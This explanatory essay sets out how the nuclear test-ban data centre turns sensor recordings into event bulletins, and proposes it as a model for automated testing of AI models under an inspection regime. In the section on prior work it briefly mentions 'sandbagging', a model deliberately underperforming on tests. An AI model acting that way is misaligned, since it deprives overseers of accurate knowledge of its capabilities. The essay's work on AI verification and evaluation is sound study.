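# The nuclear test-ban data centre as a precedent for automated testing of AI models

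## The test-ban treaty, its sensors and its data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids all nuclear explosions, everywhere. It opened for signature in New York on 24 September 1996. To check that states comply, an organisation in Vienna runs the International Monitoring System (IMS) and the International Data Centre (IDC). The IMS is a worldwide network of seismometers, underwater microphones, air-pressure sensors and air samplers. The IDC turns the network's recordings into lists of events such as earthquakes, mine blasts and, rarely, nuclear tests. Software drafts the lists and analysts correct them. Governments then draw their own conclusions from them.

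If states ever agreed to open their most capable AI models to inspection, somebody would have to run a very large number of tests, mostly by machine, and give the results to governments that do not trust one another. The IDC has decades of experience with roughly similar work. Its methods may well carry over to AI testing in some parts but not others, so each part is best considered separately.

### What the treaty forbids, and why it is not in force

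Under Article I, reprinted in the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), each party promises never to set off a nuclear explosion, whether to test a weapon or for any other reason. It must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and it may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) states explicitly that the ban has no minimum size. Even a nuclear explosion with the force of a few kilograms of TNT would break the treaty.

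No sensor network can detect every explosion that such a ban covers. Robert Floyd, the organisation's Executive Secretary, says the network can now detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more anywhere in the world. That is about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and half of the 1,000 tonnes that the network's planners originally aimed for. He gave these figures in an interview with the Kommersant reporter Elena Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* ("It worries me when states entertain a return to nuclear testing"). Floyd expects the threshold to fall further, but said the network will never register explosions close to zero. For those, the treaty relies on consultation between states, confidence-building measures and, as a last resort, an international team of inspectors on the ground.

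The inspectors cannot visit any sites yet, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, so each of them holds a veto. The 44 are the states that formally participated in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, where negotiators concluded the text, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) listed as having nuclear power or research reactors. By July 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), but nine of the 44 had not ratified.

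According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it. Russia signed and ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023. Chernenko recalls that Russia's stated reason was parity with the United States.

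Russia kept cooperating on the technical work after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty. It hosts 32 of the network's facilities, and the last of them passed certification in December 2023, after the withdrawal. Floyd told Chernenko that Russia keeps its stations running and still sends their data to Vienna.

Because the treaty is not in force, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) that it provides for does not formally exist. The signatory states set up an interim body, the Preparatory Commission, in November 1996, and its Provisional Technical Secretariat began work in March 1997. Nearly everybody calls this interim body the CTBTO, as does the Commission in its own publications. The Commission builds the monitoring system and operates it provisionally so that it will be ready when the treaty takes effect.

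Though provisional, the secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in mid-2025 and a budget of $139 million for that year. By the CTBTO's own conversion, states have given the Commission about $3.15 billion since 1997, of which around 80% went to verification. Funding is now tighter. Member states kept the budget for 2026 and 2027 at the same sum as before, with no increase for inflation. At a meeting in Vienna in August, the European Union said this worried it and urged states in arrears to pay (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

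### What the sensors record

When complete, the IMS will have 337 facilities (321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories) in 89 countries. It uses four technologies because a nuclear explosion leaves different traces underground, underwater and in the air.

Seismic stations measure waves in the ground and are the main way to detect underground tests. There are 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary ones. Hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the ocean, which travels so far that the plan needs only eleven stations. Six use hydrophones (underwater microphones), and the other five are "T-phase" stations, seismometers on land that record ocean sound after it has passed into the ground. Infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the atmosphere at frequencies too low for people to hear.

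These three technologies, which the CTBTO groups together as "waveform" monitoring, can detect and locate a release of energy. Radionuclide stations draw in air and check it for radioactive particles, and 40 of the 80 are also to have equipment for detecting radioactive noble gases. Earthquakes and mining explosives do not produce fission products, so a radionuclide detection can provide evidence that an event was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot. Noble gases matter most after underground tests, because they react with almost nothing and can seep out through rock that traps the particles. The 16 laboratories help identify the radioactive material that the stations collect.

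The station numbers in the table come from the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*, the certifications from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), and the 2024 figures for data availability from the background document.

| Facility | What it records | Planned | Certified by end of 2025 | Data availability in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground | 50 | 45 | 87.8% |
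| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground | 120 | 110 | 84.1% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 97.5% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations noble gases | 80 | 73 | 95.5% (particles), 87.3% (noble gases) |
| Laboratories | Samples from radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 | not applicable |

The certified stations and laboratories total 307, or 91% of the plan, and the CTBTO gave the same figure in July 2026. Of the 28 remaining stations, eight are finished but not yet certified, two are under construction, five are in contract negotiations, and work on 13 has not started. Noble gas systems are further behind than the rest. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had installed 32 of the 40 and certified 26.

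A certified station meets the technical specifications but does not necessarily send data every day, so the last column is best read alongside the one before it. Every station in the hydroacoustic network is certified, yet the network has one of the lowest availability figures. This is presumably due in part to the undersea cable of a station at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, for which the CTBTO scheduled a repair mission in 2026. Old equipment is a wider concern. In 2025 the secretariat and the station operators worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate major parts of certified facilities, and more than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support.

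The treaty's funding rules make the auxiliary seismic stations harder to maintain. The organisation pays to operate and maintain the other stations, but for the auxiliary ones it pays mainly to transmit and authenticate the data, and the host state pays for upkeep. Hosts in developing countries often find this hard, particularly where the station does not belong to a larger national network with a maintenance programme. Two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation only in 2025. An inspection system for another technology would also need someone to pay for routine upkeep every year, because funding shortfalls eventually lead to missing data.

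### Stations, data centre and national offices

The host states own and operate the stations under the overall authority of the secretariat. The IDC collects and processes the recordings. National data centres (NDCs), which individual states run, receive the recordings and the IDC's bulletins and can analyse both independently.

A closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links carries data from the stations to Vienna and from Vienna to the capitals. It carries about 36 gigabytes of data and bulletins a day, a modest amount by present standards. Its availability in 2025 was 96.6%, against a target of 99.5%. The CTBTO attributes most of the shortfall to power cuts and building work at particular stations. Excluding those sites, availability was 99.6%.

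The treaty's protocol obliges the IDC to routinely apply both automatic processing and human analysis to the raw data, and to archive the results. The archive now covers about 30 years. States receive the standard bulletins free of charge and make the final judgement on what any event was. The treaty also promises every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all stored data, so a government that doubts a bulletin can reanalyse the same recordings.

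States have this right in law, but their ability to use it varies enormously. The national data centre of the United States writes analysis software that the IDC has adopted as a baseline for its own new system, while other states had no working data centre until recently. The protocol requires the IDC to help states build the capacity to receive and analyse the data. The CTBTO distributes a free software package, "NDC in a box", and since 2022 it has run a programme called National Data Centres for All. By the end of 2025, 17 states had set up or revived a data centre through the programme, most recently Somalia and Latvia, and 19 had received equipment. If states are to judge the evidence themselves, they need people who can analyse it, because otherwise most of them will in effect be choosing whose analysis to believe.

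### The other half of the comparison

The body that would inspect AI models is hypothetical, but it would work with models and tests familiar to people who test AI today. A *declared model* is an AI model that its developer or its state has reported to the inspecting body and opened to testing. An *automated evaluation* is software that runs tests on a declared model and grades the results.

In a single test, the software might give the model the task of breaking into a simulated company network and copying a certain file, along with the tools to attempt it. The model writes out a plan, issues commands, reads the output and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of time. The *transcript* is the full record of what the software gave the model and what the model wrote and did. An *automated grader* then turns the transcript into a result. For the stolen file, the grader can be a few lines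 of code that check whether the file left the network. Grading other tasks takes judgement, for example about whether a page of laboratory advice would really help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. The grader for such tasks is often a second AI model that follows written marking instructions.

Automated testing of AI models resembles the work of the data centre in Vienna. Transcripts correspond to station recordings, the grader to the software that drafts the event lists, and the people who reread doubtful transcripts to the analysts. The errors are also broadly similar. A grader can miss a dangerous performance, as the IDC's software can miss an explosion, and it can report one that never took place. But the two differ in coverage, and better software cannot change that. The IMS covers the whole planet regardless of what states declare, while an automated evaluation covers only the models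 that somebody has handed over.

### Who has compared the two

The proposal that borrows most directly from the test-ban system came from Uppsala University in June 2026. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties to ask what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need. They found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring, such as the IMS, at eight to nine times the rate of arrangements in which states inspect one another. They also found that multilateral treaties use institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, against 4.9% for bilateral ones, and they call this a strong precedent for a purpose-built AI inspectorate. The difference is large, but multilateral treaties still do without such inspectors slightly more than half the time.

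The proposed organisation would be modelled institutionally on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and would draw lessons for its architecture from the CTBTO. Its first layer would be a "Global AI Monitoring Network" that gathers data on power grids, semiconductor exports and cloud use, plus any telemetry that companies volunteer. The second layer would be on-site inspections. There would also be a right of challenge, which an anomaly in computing activity could trigger automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

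The proposal borrows the idea of a permanent sensor network from the test-ban treaty and applies it mainly to computing power. Such a network might reveal that somebody is training a large model, but not what the model can do, which is what an evaluation is for. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise this difficulty in general terms. They point out that an AI inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas a chemical weapons inspector can check whether a substance is present. Their automatic trigger also goes further than the test-ban treaty, under which an on-site inspection begins with a request from a state. The false-alarm rate of the software behind such a trigger limits how useful it can be. They leave its calibration to later work, which is where the IDC's long record of errors and corrections would help them most.

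Other work on AI verification has mostly focused on subjects other than model testing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus on specialised chips and data centres, on the reasonable ground that hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. They conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They cover model evaluation in a separate appendix, under the heading of open-ended challenges. The first challenge they list is "sandbagging", when a model performs worse on a test than it is able to.

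*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check states' nuclear programmes and rates how feasible an AI version of each would be. The IAEA suits this comparison because much of its work is checking declarations. One of the tools works much like the IDC. Twice a day, software gathers news reports, scientific papers and other public material for the agency, tags each item and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct the tags. However, Krawec's AI version is a public database of news and documents about AI, and her proposals for testing models don't use this division of work between software and analysts.

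No published study appears to use the IDC's processing itself, with its automatic lists, human corrections and measured errors, as a model for testing AI systems.

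## How raw signals become an event bulletin

Suppose a small earthquake happens at noon under a remote mountain range. Two primary seismic stations record it from 3,000 and 5,000 kilometres away, and an auxiliary station records it from 1,000. Software at the IDC in Vienna has to find the signals in the recordings, work out which ones came from the same event and estimate where it happened. Analysts then correct the result. *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by the centre's staff, describes the process down to the software settings.

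### Detecting a signal at one station

Primary stations send their data continuously, and 97% of it should reach Vienna within five minutes. Each station signs its data with a cryptographic key held in tamper-resistant hardware, so a recipient can check that nobody has altered the recording. The software processes seismic data in ten-minute blocks, starting each one when 95% of it has arrived. It first repairs or masks faulty stretches, such as spikes, gaps and runs of identical values. If more than about a third of a channel is unusable, the software usually leaves that channel out of the block.

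The ground is always moving, so a signal has to stand out from this background noise. Both primary stations in the example are arrays, as are 30 of the 50 in the treaty's plan. An array is a group of seismometers spread over several kilometres. A wave from a distant event might cross it at an apparent speed of 12 kilometres per second, reaching one seismometer a quarter of a second after another 3 kilometres away. The software shifts the recordings to remove these delays and adds them together to form what seismologists call a beam. This strengthens the wave's signal, while unrelated noise mostly cancels out. Since nobody knows in advance where a wave will come from, the software forms many beams, each for a particular direction, speed and range of frequencies.

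The software detects signals by comparing two running averages of the size of the ground motion in each beam. The short-term average (STA) covers about one second. The long-term average (LTA) covers about a minute and represents the background. The software records a detection when STA divided by LTA exceeds a set threshold. For example, an STA of 9 units and an LTA of 2 units give a ratio of 4.5, which is above a typical threshold of 3.5.

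The software updates the long-term average with every new sample, roughly as follows:

LTA(new) = (1 − 1/L) × LTA(old) + (1/L) × STA

Here L is the number of samples in the long window, which is 2,400 for a station that takes 40 samples a second. Each update moves the background by only 1/2,400 of the gap between the two averages, so a sudden signal barely changes it at first. The STA in this formula also comes from slightly earlier in the recording, which helps keep a signal from raising its own background.

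Thresholds vary between stations and frequency bands. Coyne and colleagues give example settings for a three-component station, which records vertical, north-south and east-west motion at a single point. Its thresholds for vertical motion run from 3.5 at low frequencies to 6 at high ones. When several beams cross their thresholds at nearly the same time, the software keeps the one with the highest ratio. In a recording from GERES, a German array, three beams reached 4.4, 7.5 and 3.0, against thresholds of 3.4, 3.5 and 4.0. The first two triggered, and the software kept the one at 7.5. Lower thresholds would catch weaker signals but also pass more noise to the later stages.

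The software then adjusts the signal's arrival time by up to two seconds, using a statistical test to find where noise gives way to signal. To measure the wave's direction and slowness, it tries many combinations of the two and chooses the one that makes the array's recordings add up most strongly. Slowness is the inverse of the wave's apparent speed across the array, so a speed of 12 kilometres per second corresponds to a slowness of about 0.08 seconds per kilometre.

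Slowness gives a rough idea of distance. Waves from far away come up steeply from below, so they seem to cross an array faster than waves from closer sources, which arrive at a shallower angle. The software labels a wave with an apparent speed of 11 kilometres per second or more as a distant P wave (the fastest type of seismic wave), from over 2,200 kilometres away. Between 5.7 and 11 the label is a P wave from closer by, between 2.9 and 5.7 an S wave (a slower type that follows the P wave), and below 2.9 noise. The exact limits vary between stations. A three-component station has to infer direction and slowness from how the ground moves at one point, which is less accurate than using an array.

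### Combining the stations

Each of the two arrays has now supplied one detection from the noon earthquake. The database also contains detections from everything else that shook the ground that day. The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* reports that a typical day has more than 100 earthquakes. Network processing works out which detections came from the same source.

Global Association (GA), the program that groups detections into events for the automatic lists, searches a grid of points covering the whole Earth. For each point, it checks whether detections at different stations fit a single event there, given how long waves take to travel to each station. The same detection can fit several candidate events, so many candidates overlap and GA has to select among them.

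A further calculation refines the location. It has four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and time. For every measurement, the software computes a residual:

residual = (observed value − predicted value) / σ, where σ² = (model error)² + (measurement error)²

The software then adjusts the unknowns step by step to minimize the sum of the squared residuals. Dividing by σ gives precise measurements more influence than rough ones. The software stops once an adjustment moves the event by less than 0.5 kilometres and 0.5 seconds. It also calculates an error ellipse, an area on the map that should contain the true location with 90% probability.

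Each array supplies a direction and a slowness as well as an arrival time, so the two arrays give six measurements for the noon event. The two arrival times alone could not determine the four unknowns. These extra measurements make arrays especially useful for small events that few stations record.

GA's candidates must also meet the event definition criteria, which set the agreed minimum evidence from stations. Each measurement used to locate the event has a weight, and the event's score is the sum of these weights. Coyne and colleagues list the weights as follows:

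| Signal and station | Arrival time | Direction | Slowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First P-type wave at a primary array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Later wave at a primary array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First P-type wave at a primary three-component station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later wave at a primary three-component station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Hydroacoustic signal | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Infrasound signal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
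| Any wave at an auxiliary station | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An event must score at least 3.55 to enter an automatic list. The noon earthquake scores 1.8 at each of two arrays, for a total of 3.6, which is just enough.

### Three automatic lists

The first list, SEL1, appears about an hour after the signals reach the stations. It uses only the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. Infrasound takes too long to arrive. At roughly 0.3 kilometres per second, it takes about two and three-quarter hours to travel 3,000 kilometres, while a P wave takes about six minutes.

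The IDC also uses SEL1 to choose which auxiliary stations to contact. These stations do not send their data continuously, so the IDC has to request a specific stretch of recording from each one, and it needs an approximate time and place to know what to request. After the primary network detects an event, the software emails requests to all auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the preliminary location, and to any others that probably recorded the event. The stations also reply by email.

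*Effectively Are IMS Auxiliary Seismic Data Used in IDC Automatic Processing?* (2013) quotes the draft operational manual's two reasons for these requests, which are to confirm that events are valid and to locate them better. In the example, the station 1,000 kilometres away supplies a clear recording, which probably shrinks the error ellipse, but the score stays at 3.6 because auxiliary stations carry no weight in it. The weakness of requesting extra data only for suspected events is that no request goes out if the primary stations miss an event entirely.

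SEL2 adds the auxiliary recordings and the infrasound. SEL3 adds data that arrived late. Analysts work from SEL3, and no human reviews anything before then.

Published accounts disagree about how long this takes. The CTBTO's current description and *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, a poster by IDC analysts Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, put the three lists at one, four and six hours. In 2008, the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre* put them at two, six and twelve hours, with the reviewed bulletin after four to six days. The schedule probably changed. Mialle, Brown and Arora (2019), in *Advances in Operational Processing at the International Data Centre*, report that the IDC has revised its deadlines since 2010.

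| Product | What it adds | Delay in 2008 | Delay now |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEL1 | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic data | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| SEL2 | Auxiliary seismic and infrasound data | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| SEL3 | Late-arriving data | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | Analysts' corrections | 4 to 6 days | Target of 10 days |

Even recent accounts differ slightly. Coyne and colleagues put SEL2 at three hours, and Graham and Le Bras put SEL1 at an hour and a half in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*.

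The automatic lists have become faster, but the reviewed bulletin has not clearly done so. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the older one describes actual practice and the newer one is a target. The target will be 48 hours once the treaty enters into force. It is short partly because an on-site inspection must follow a suspicious event fairly quickly, and states will want the reviewed evidence before they request one.

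### What the analysts do

An analyst reviews every event on SEL3 against the recordings, first to decide whether it is real. GA sometimes combines unrelated signals into an event that never happened, and the analyst discards it. For a real event, the analyst checks each arrival and removes any that don't belong to it.

Analysts correct timing more often than anything else. The IDC assumes an error of 0.7 to 1.7 seconds for an arrival time that the software picks, and 0.1 to 1.1 seconds for one that an analyst picks. Graham and Le Bras report that analysts retimed 47% of the arrivals in REB events and changed the wave type of 32%. Another 23% were arrivals that the analysts had added. The software had found many of these events but had not described them very accurately.

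Other errors affect whole events. The analyst separates "mixed" events, which contain signals from two sources, and merges "split" events, where GA has formed two events from one source. These corrections matter particularly after a large earthquake, when aftershocks can follow so closely that their signals overlap at distant stations.

Analysts also look for events that the automatic lists missed. A tool called Scanner proposes candidates from arrivals that fit calculated travel times, and NET-VISA, a newer program, proposes more. Analysts also build events by hand when they notice a strong signal that doesn't belong to any listed event. Senior staff then review the locations and arrivals, followed by a final check that the whole bulletin is consistent.

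For the noon earthquake, the analyst might move one arrival by a second and confirm the auxiliary station's recording. The event is real and its location looks reasonable, so the analyst saves it.

### Why a real event can miss the official bulletin

When analysts save an event, it enters the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). The rules are fairly generous. According to Graham and Le Bras, an event needs usable signals at three stations in different places, two infrasound stations, or two hydroacoustic stations. Analysts can also save an event of particular interest that meets none of these conditions. Auxiliary stations count, so the noon earthquake qualifies with its two arrays and one auxiliary station.

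The REB is stricter. It requires at least three primary stations, a category that here includes hydroacoustic and infrasound stations, and a score of at least 4.6. The noon earthquake has two primary stations and a score of 3.6, so it fails both tests:

- **Station count.** The auxiliary station does not count, so the total is two, however clear its recording is.
- **Score.** 1.8 + 1.8 + 0 = 3.6, which is 1.0 too low.

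If the analyst found a later wave at one of the arrays, with a usable time, direction and slowness, the score would rise by 1.5, to 5.1. The event would still fail because it would have only two primary stations. If instead a primary three-component station had also recorded the first P wave, it would have added 1.4, and the event would have entered the REB with a score of 5.0. Three such stations without any array would meet the station count, but their score of 4.2 would be too low.

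Accounts differ on whether the score must reach 4.6 or exceed it. The difference matters because one array and two three-component stations score exactly 4.6. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos (2025), in *Influence of Event Definition Criteria (EDC) on IDC SHI products*, applied the rule as "more than 4.5" to the LEB events of 2015 to 2024. All the weights are multiples of 0.1, so a score of 4.6 passes. This produced only 13 more events than the 363,133 in the actual REB, which is good evidence that 4.6 is enough.

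The noon earthquake is a typical case. In the same ten years, 84,825 LEB events scored at least 3.5 but failed the REB criteria, and 70% of them scored 3.6 to 3.7. Two arrays, two infrasound stations or two hydrophone stations score exactly 3.6 if every measurement counts. The gap between the bulletins has also widened as the network has grown. In 2002, the LEB had 24,114 events and the REB had 23,082, about 4% fewer. In 2024, the LEB had 47,553 and the REB had 34,849, about 27% fewer. The LEB events in Nikolova and Spiliopoulos's study failed the requirement for three primary stations more often than any other requirement.

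The rule is arguably out of date. Pearce, then at the CTBTO, explains in *Role of 'Event Definition Criteria'* (2013) that the prototype data centre introduced the criteria in the mid-1990s mainly to limit analysts' workload. They take no account of how precisely an event can be located. He argues for criteria based only on event quality, applied as a final filter. Nikolova and Spiliopoulos similarly propose requiring at least two primary stations, a score above 3.5 and an error ellipse smaller than 10,000 square kilometres. They estimate that this would enlarge the REB by 10 to 17%. They also point out that signals from infrasound and hydroacoustic events often reach only two stations because of conditions in the air and sea, even when the signals are good.

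The argument for a strict rule is that states need an official bulletin they can rely on, and requiring a third station makes a mistaken association less likely. Limiting analysts' workload is a weak reason to leave out events already in the LEB, since analysts have done most of the work on them. States can still see these events, because their authorised users can obtain the LEB.

### How much work this is

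Qorbani and colleagues counted about 1,270,000 events in SEL3 between June 1999 and May 2023. Over the same period, analysts recorded 945,000 events in the LEB and 760,000 in the REB. The LEB and REB totals include events that the automatic lists had missed, so analysts rejected more SEL3 entries than the difference between the totals. In 2024, the LEB averaged about 130 events a day and the REB about 95. Almost all of them were earthquakes or other events irrelevant to the treaty, and software screens out many of these in the next stage.

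The volume is also very uneven. The Indian Ocean earthquake of December 2004 and the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 both set off long series of aftershocks, each of which needed its own review. Staff numbers have grown only slightly, while the number of events has risen much more. Qorbani and colleagues estimate that at least 20% of the workload exceeds the capacity of the analysis unit, which often brings in two external helpers. Analysts can catch up after a busy week under the current ten-day target, but they mostly could not under the 48-hour target that would apply once the treaty enters into force. Meeting that target would probably require more analysts, better software or both.

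### The same stages in AI testing

Each stage has a rough counterpart in the automated testing of a declared model. The examples in the last column use the task of stealing a file from a simulated company network.

| At the IDC | In AI testing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Station record | Transcript | The full record of one attempt |
| Detection | Flagged step | The command that copies the file out |
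| Event | Finding | The model can break into networks of this kind |
| Automatic list | Provisional report | Findings from the graders alone |
| Reviewed bulletin | Reviewed report | Findings after people have read the transcripts |

Before an inspecting body could publish a provisional result and then a reviewed one, it would need its own version of the event definition criteria, fixing in advance how much evidence makes a finding. The IDC can count stations because local noise at one station rarely coincides with local noise at another. Ten transcripts from the same test do not give the same protection, because the grader may repeat a mistake in the marking instructions ten times. The rule would therefore have to count different tests or independently built graders, not just repeated runs.

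The body would also need access to the model after the first result. A provisional finding should lead to further tests of that ability, much as SEL1 leads to requests for auxiliary data. These tests would have to use the same version of the model, so the developer would have to keep it available and unchanged until they were finished. Reviewers would need complete transcripts, signed when the software creates them, and the authority to reject a finding or add one that the graders missed. The body would need enough reviewers to meet the deadline even when several developers declare new models in the same week.

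The hardest question may be who should see the provisional report. A false entry on SEL1 usually does little harm because most entries are earthquakes, for which nobody is blamed. But a false finding about an AI model would be tied to a named developer and could cause a political row before anyone had read the transcript. Sending provisional findings only to the state that declared the model would reduce this risk but give that state a head start on everyone else.

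## Events the automatic lists miss and events they invent

GA, the program that groups detections into events, misses some real events and builds false ones from unrelated signals. The IDC keeps the automatic lists as well as the analysts' corrected versions, so its staff and outside researchers can count both kinds of error.

### Overlap and inconsistency

Two percentages describe how closely an automatic list matches the official bulletin (REB). *Overlap* is the share of REB events that the automatic list contains. *Inconsistency* is the share of entries on the automatic list that have no counterpart in the REB. A perfect list would have an overlap of 100% and an inconsistency of 0%.

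From July 2018 to July 2019, SEL3 contained an average of 69.75% of the events in the REB (the overlap), and an average of 55.90% of its entries matched no REB event (the inconsistency). For every 100 REB events, SEL3 therefore had about 159 entries (70 ÷ 0.441), of which about 70 matched REB events and 89 did not. Analysts had to find the other 30 REB events some other way. These counts assume that each entry matches at most one event, which is roughly but not always true. NET-VISA, the newer program, does better on both measures.

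SEL1, the earliest list, has a similar problem. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 587,407 SEL1 events from 2013 to 2023 with the LEB and found no match for about 58% of them. The LEB includes more events than the REB, so this result is somewhat worse than SEL3's.

### Real events that count as errors

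An entry without an REB counterpart may still be a real event. The noon earthquake from the previous section reached the LEB but not the REB, so it adds to SEL3's inconsistency.

An event that seismologists call "false" may still be real. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, explain that a "false" event hypothesis is one that analysts rejected because it did not meet the event definition criteria. Every day, the analysts save a few events in the Late Event Bulletin (LEB) that are formally false but probably real. Many are based on data from only two stations, and in several regions, including the area around North Korea, such events come from mining.

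Analysts reject about 43% of the automatic events in an average year. If that rate held in 2018 and 2019, they rejected about 68 of the 159 entries in the example, which leaves about 21 of the 89 unmatched entries that they did not reject. Some of these 21 were presumably real events too weakly recorded for the REB. Analysts may have changed others so much that they no longer matched. *Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011), from the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR, states that most SEL3 events are real, which is consistent with a 43% rejection rate.

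### How many events analysts add

IDC staff report that analysts have to add a smaller share of events themselves than the 30% of the REB that an overlap of about 70% suggests. In *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts*, Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that about 20% of LEB events were not in SEL3. In *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*, Ali and Alamneh report that analysts add 17 to 21% of events by scanning the recordings. At the 2024 average of 130 LEB events a day, 20% would be 26 events.

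The results probably differ mainly because the studies use different rules to decide whether two events are the same. Rambolamanana and colleagues matched events by their identifier, a number that stays with an event even when an analyst changes its time, place and arrivals. For the overlap figure, an automatic event matches an REB event if it shares at least two arrivals with it, lies within 20 degrees of it and has an origin time within 120 seconds of it.

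Suppose GA builds an event from one correct arrival and two wrong ones. The analyst removes the wrong arrivals, adds four that GA left out and moves the event 3,000 kilometres. The event keeps its identifier, so a study that uses identifiers counts it as found by SEL3. But the two versions share only one arrival, so the overlap calculation counts it as missed. Both counts are defensible, because the identifier shows whether the software gave the analyst a starting point, while shared arrivals show whether it built roughly the right event. The studies also cover different years and bulletins, which may explain some of the gap.

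### How unrelated signals become an event

GA has to work with a sparse network. Cohen and colleagues had data from 45 primary seismic stations for the entire planet, and a small earthquake may reach only three or four of them. The software would lose most small events if it required signals from many stations, so it requires only a few, and unrelated signals sometimes fit together by chance.

Suppose an array picks up 200 stray signals a day, about one every seven minutes. GA takes a detection from another station and checks whether it and one of the array's signals could both have come from a particular point on the map. The chance that a stray signal falls within five seconds of the predicted time is only about 2%, but GA checks a whole grid of points for every detection, so it will find many accidental fits. The direction and slowness of the signals rule out most of these, though less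 reliably at three-component stations.

Analysts can often recognise an accidental event by looking at the stations that recorded nothing, but GA uses only the stations that recorded a signal. NORSAR gives the example of an SEL3 event in northwest Africa built from signals at four stations. Three of the four had almost no chance of detecting an event of that size at that location. TORD, a station in Niger, had a 98% chance of detecting it but recorded nothing. In total, 22 stations were more likely to detect the event than the third most likely of the four. The event was clearly false, and the analysts had left it out of both the LEB and the REB.

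Some bad entries come from unrelated signals, but others are split events, in which all the signals are genuine. Splits happen most easily with large earthquakes, which produce many later waves that GA can mistake for the first waves of another event.

Aftershocks cause the automatic lists both to miss events and to invent them, since hundreds of earthquakes may occur in the same area within hours. Kitov (2026) reports in *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* that many signals the IDC had not assigned to any event were very similar to those of the aftershocks it listed after this magnitude 8.8 earthquake. When two such signals arrive a few seconds apart, the software usually can't separate them, so an analyst has to decide. The magnitude 9.1 Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 led to so many automatic events and signals that Kitov calls interactive analysis "impossible".

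### Which real events go missing

Ali and Alamneh report that the great majority of events analysts add are small, with magnitudes below 4.0, and that most have fewer than eight arrivals usable for location. Missed events also often occur in regions with high background noise.

Small events are easily missed because few stations record them. If 30 stations record an earthquake, GA can lose ten of the signals and still find it. But if only three arrays record it and the software loses two of the signals, the remaining array can't reach the required score alone.

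The software can lose a signal at several stages. The signal may be too weak to cross the detection threshold. If it is strong enough, the software may still misread its speed and label it as noise, and GA deliberately leaves such detections out when it forms events. GA may also assign the signal to a different event. Lowering the threshold would solve only the first problem.

Missing small events matters for the treaty because a small nuclear test would produce a small event. Analysts recover many of them, but their search is not exhaustive. As of 2020, analysts reviewed SEL3 and the scanning tools' suggestions but did not then go back through all the recordings by hand.

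### Using silent stations to reject false events

Since analysts already reject events because of silent stations, software could presumably learn to do the same. The first step is to estimate how likely each station is to detect an event of a given magnitude in a given region. NORSAR used this formula:

P(m) = Φ((m − μ) / σ)

Here m is the event's magnitude and μ is the magnitude at which the station detects half the events from that region. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ determines how quickly the detection probability rises with magnitude. One of NORSAR's methods gave a μ of 3.81 for ARCES, an array in northern Norway, and a region of China about 6,300 kilometres away. If σ were 0.3, ARCES would detect 50% of events at magnitude 3.81 and about 98% at magnitude 4.41. The software also has to check that the station was working at the time, because a missing detection from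 a broken station is not evidence that no event occurred.

Cohen and colleagues built a full scoring system around the same idea. For each SEL1 event, they calculated how well the observed pattern of detections, silences, arrival times and amplitudes fitted a real event at that time and place. The score for silent stations is the average of this quantity:

log(1 − probability of detection)

If a station had a 5% chance of detecting the event but did not detect it, it contributes log(0.95), or about −0.05, which is hardly any penalty. If the chance was 98%, it contributes log(0.02), or about −3.9.

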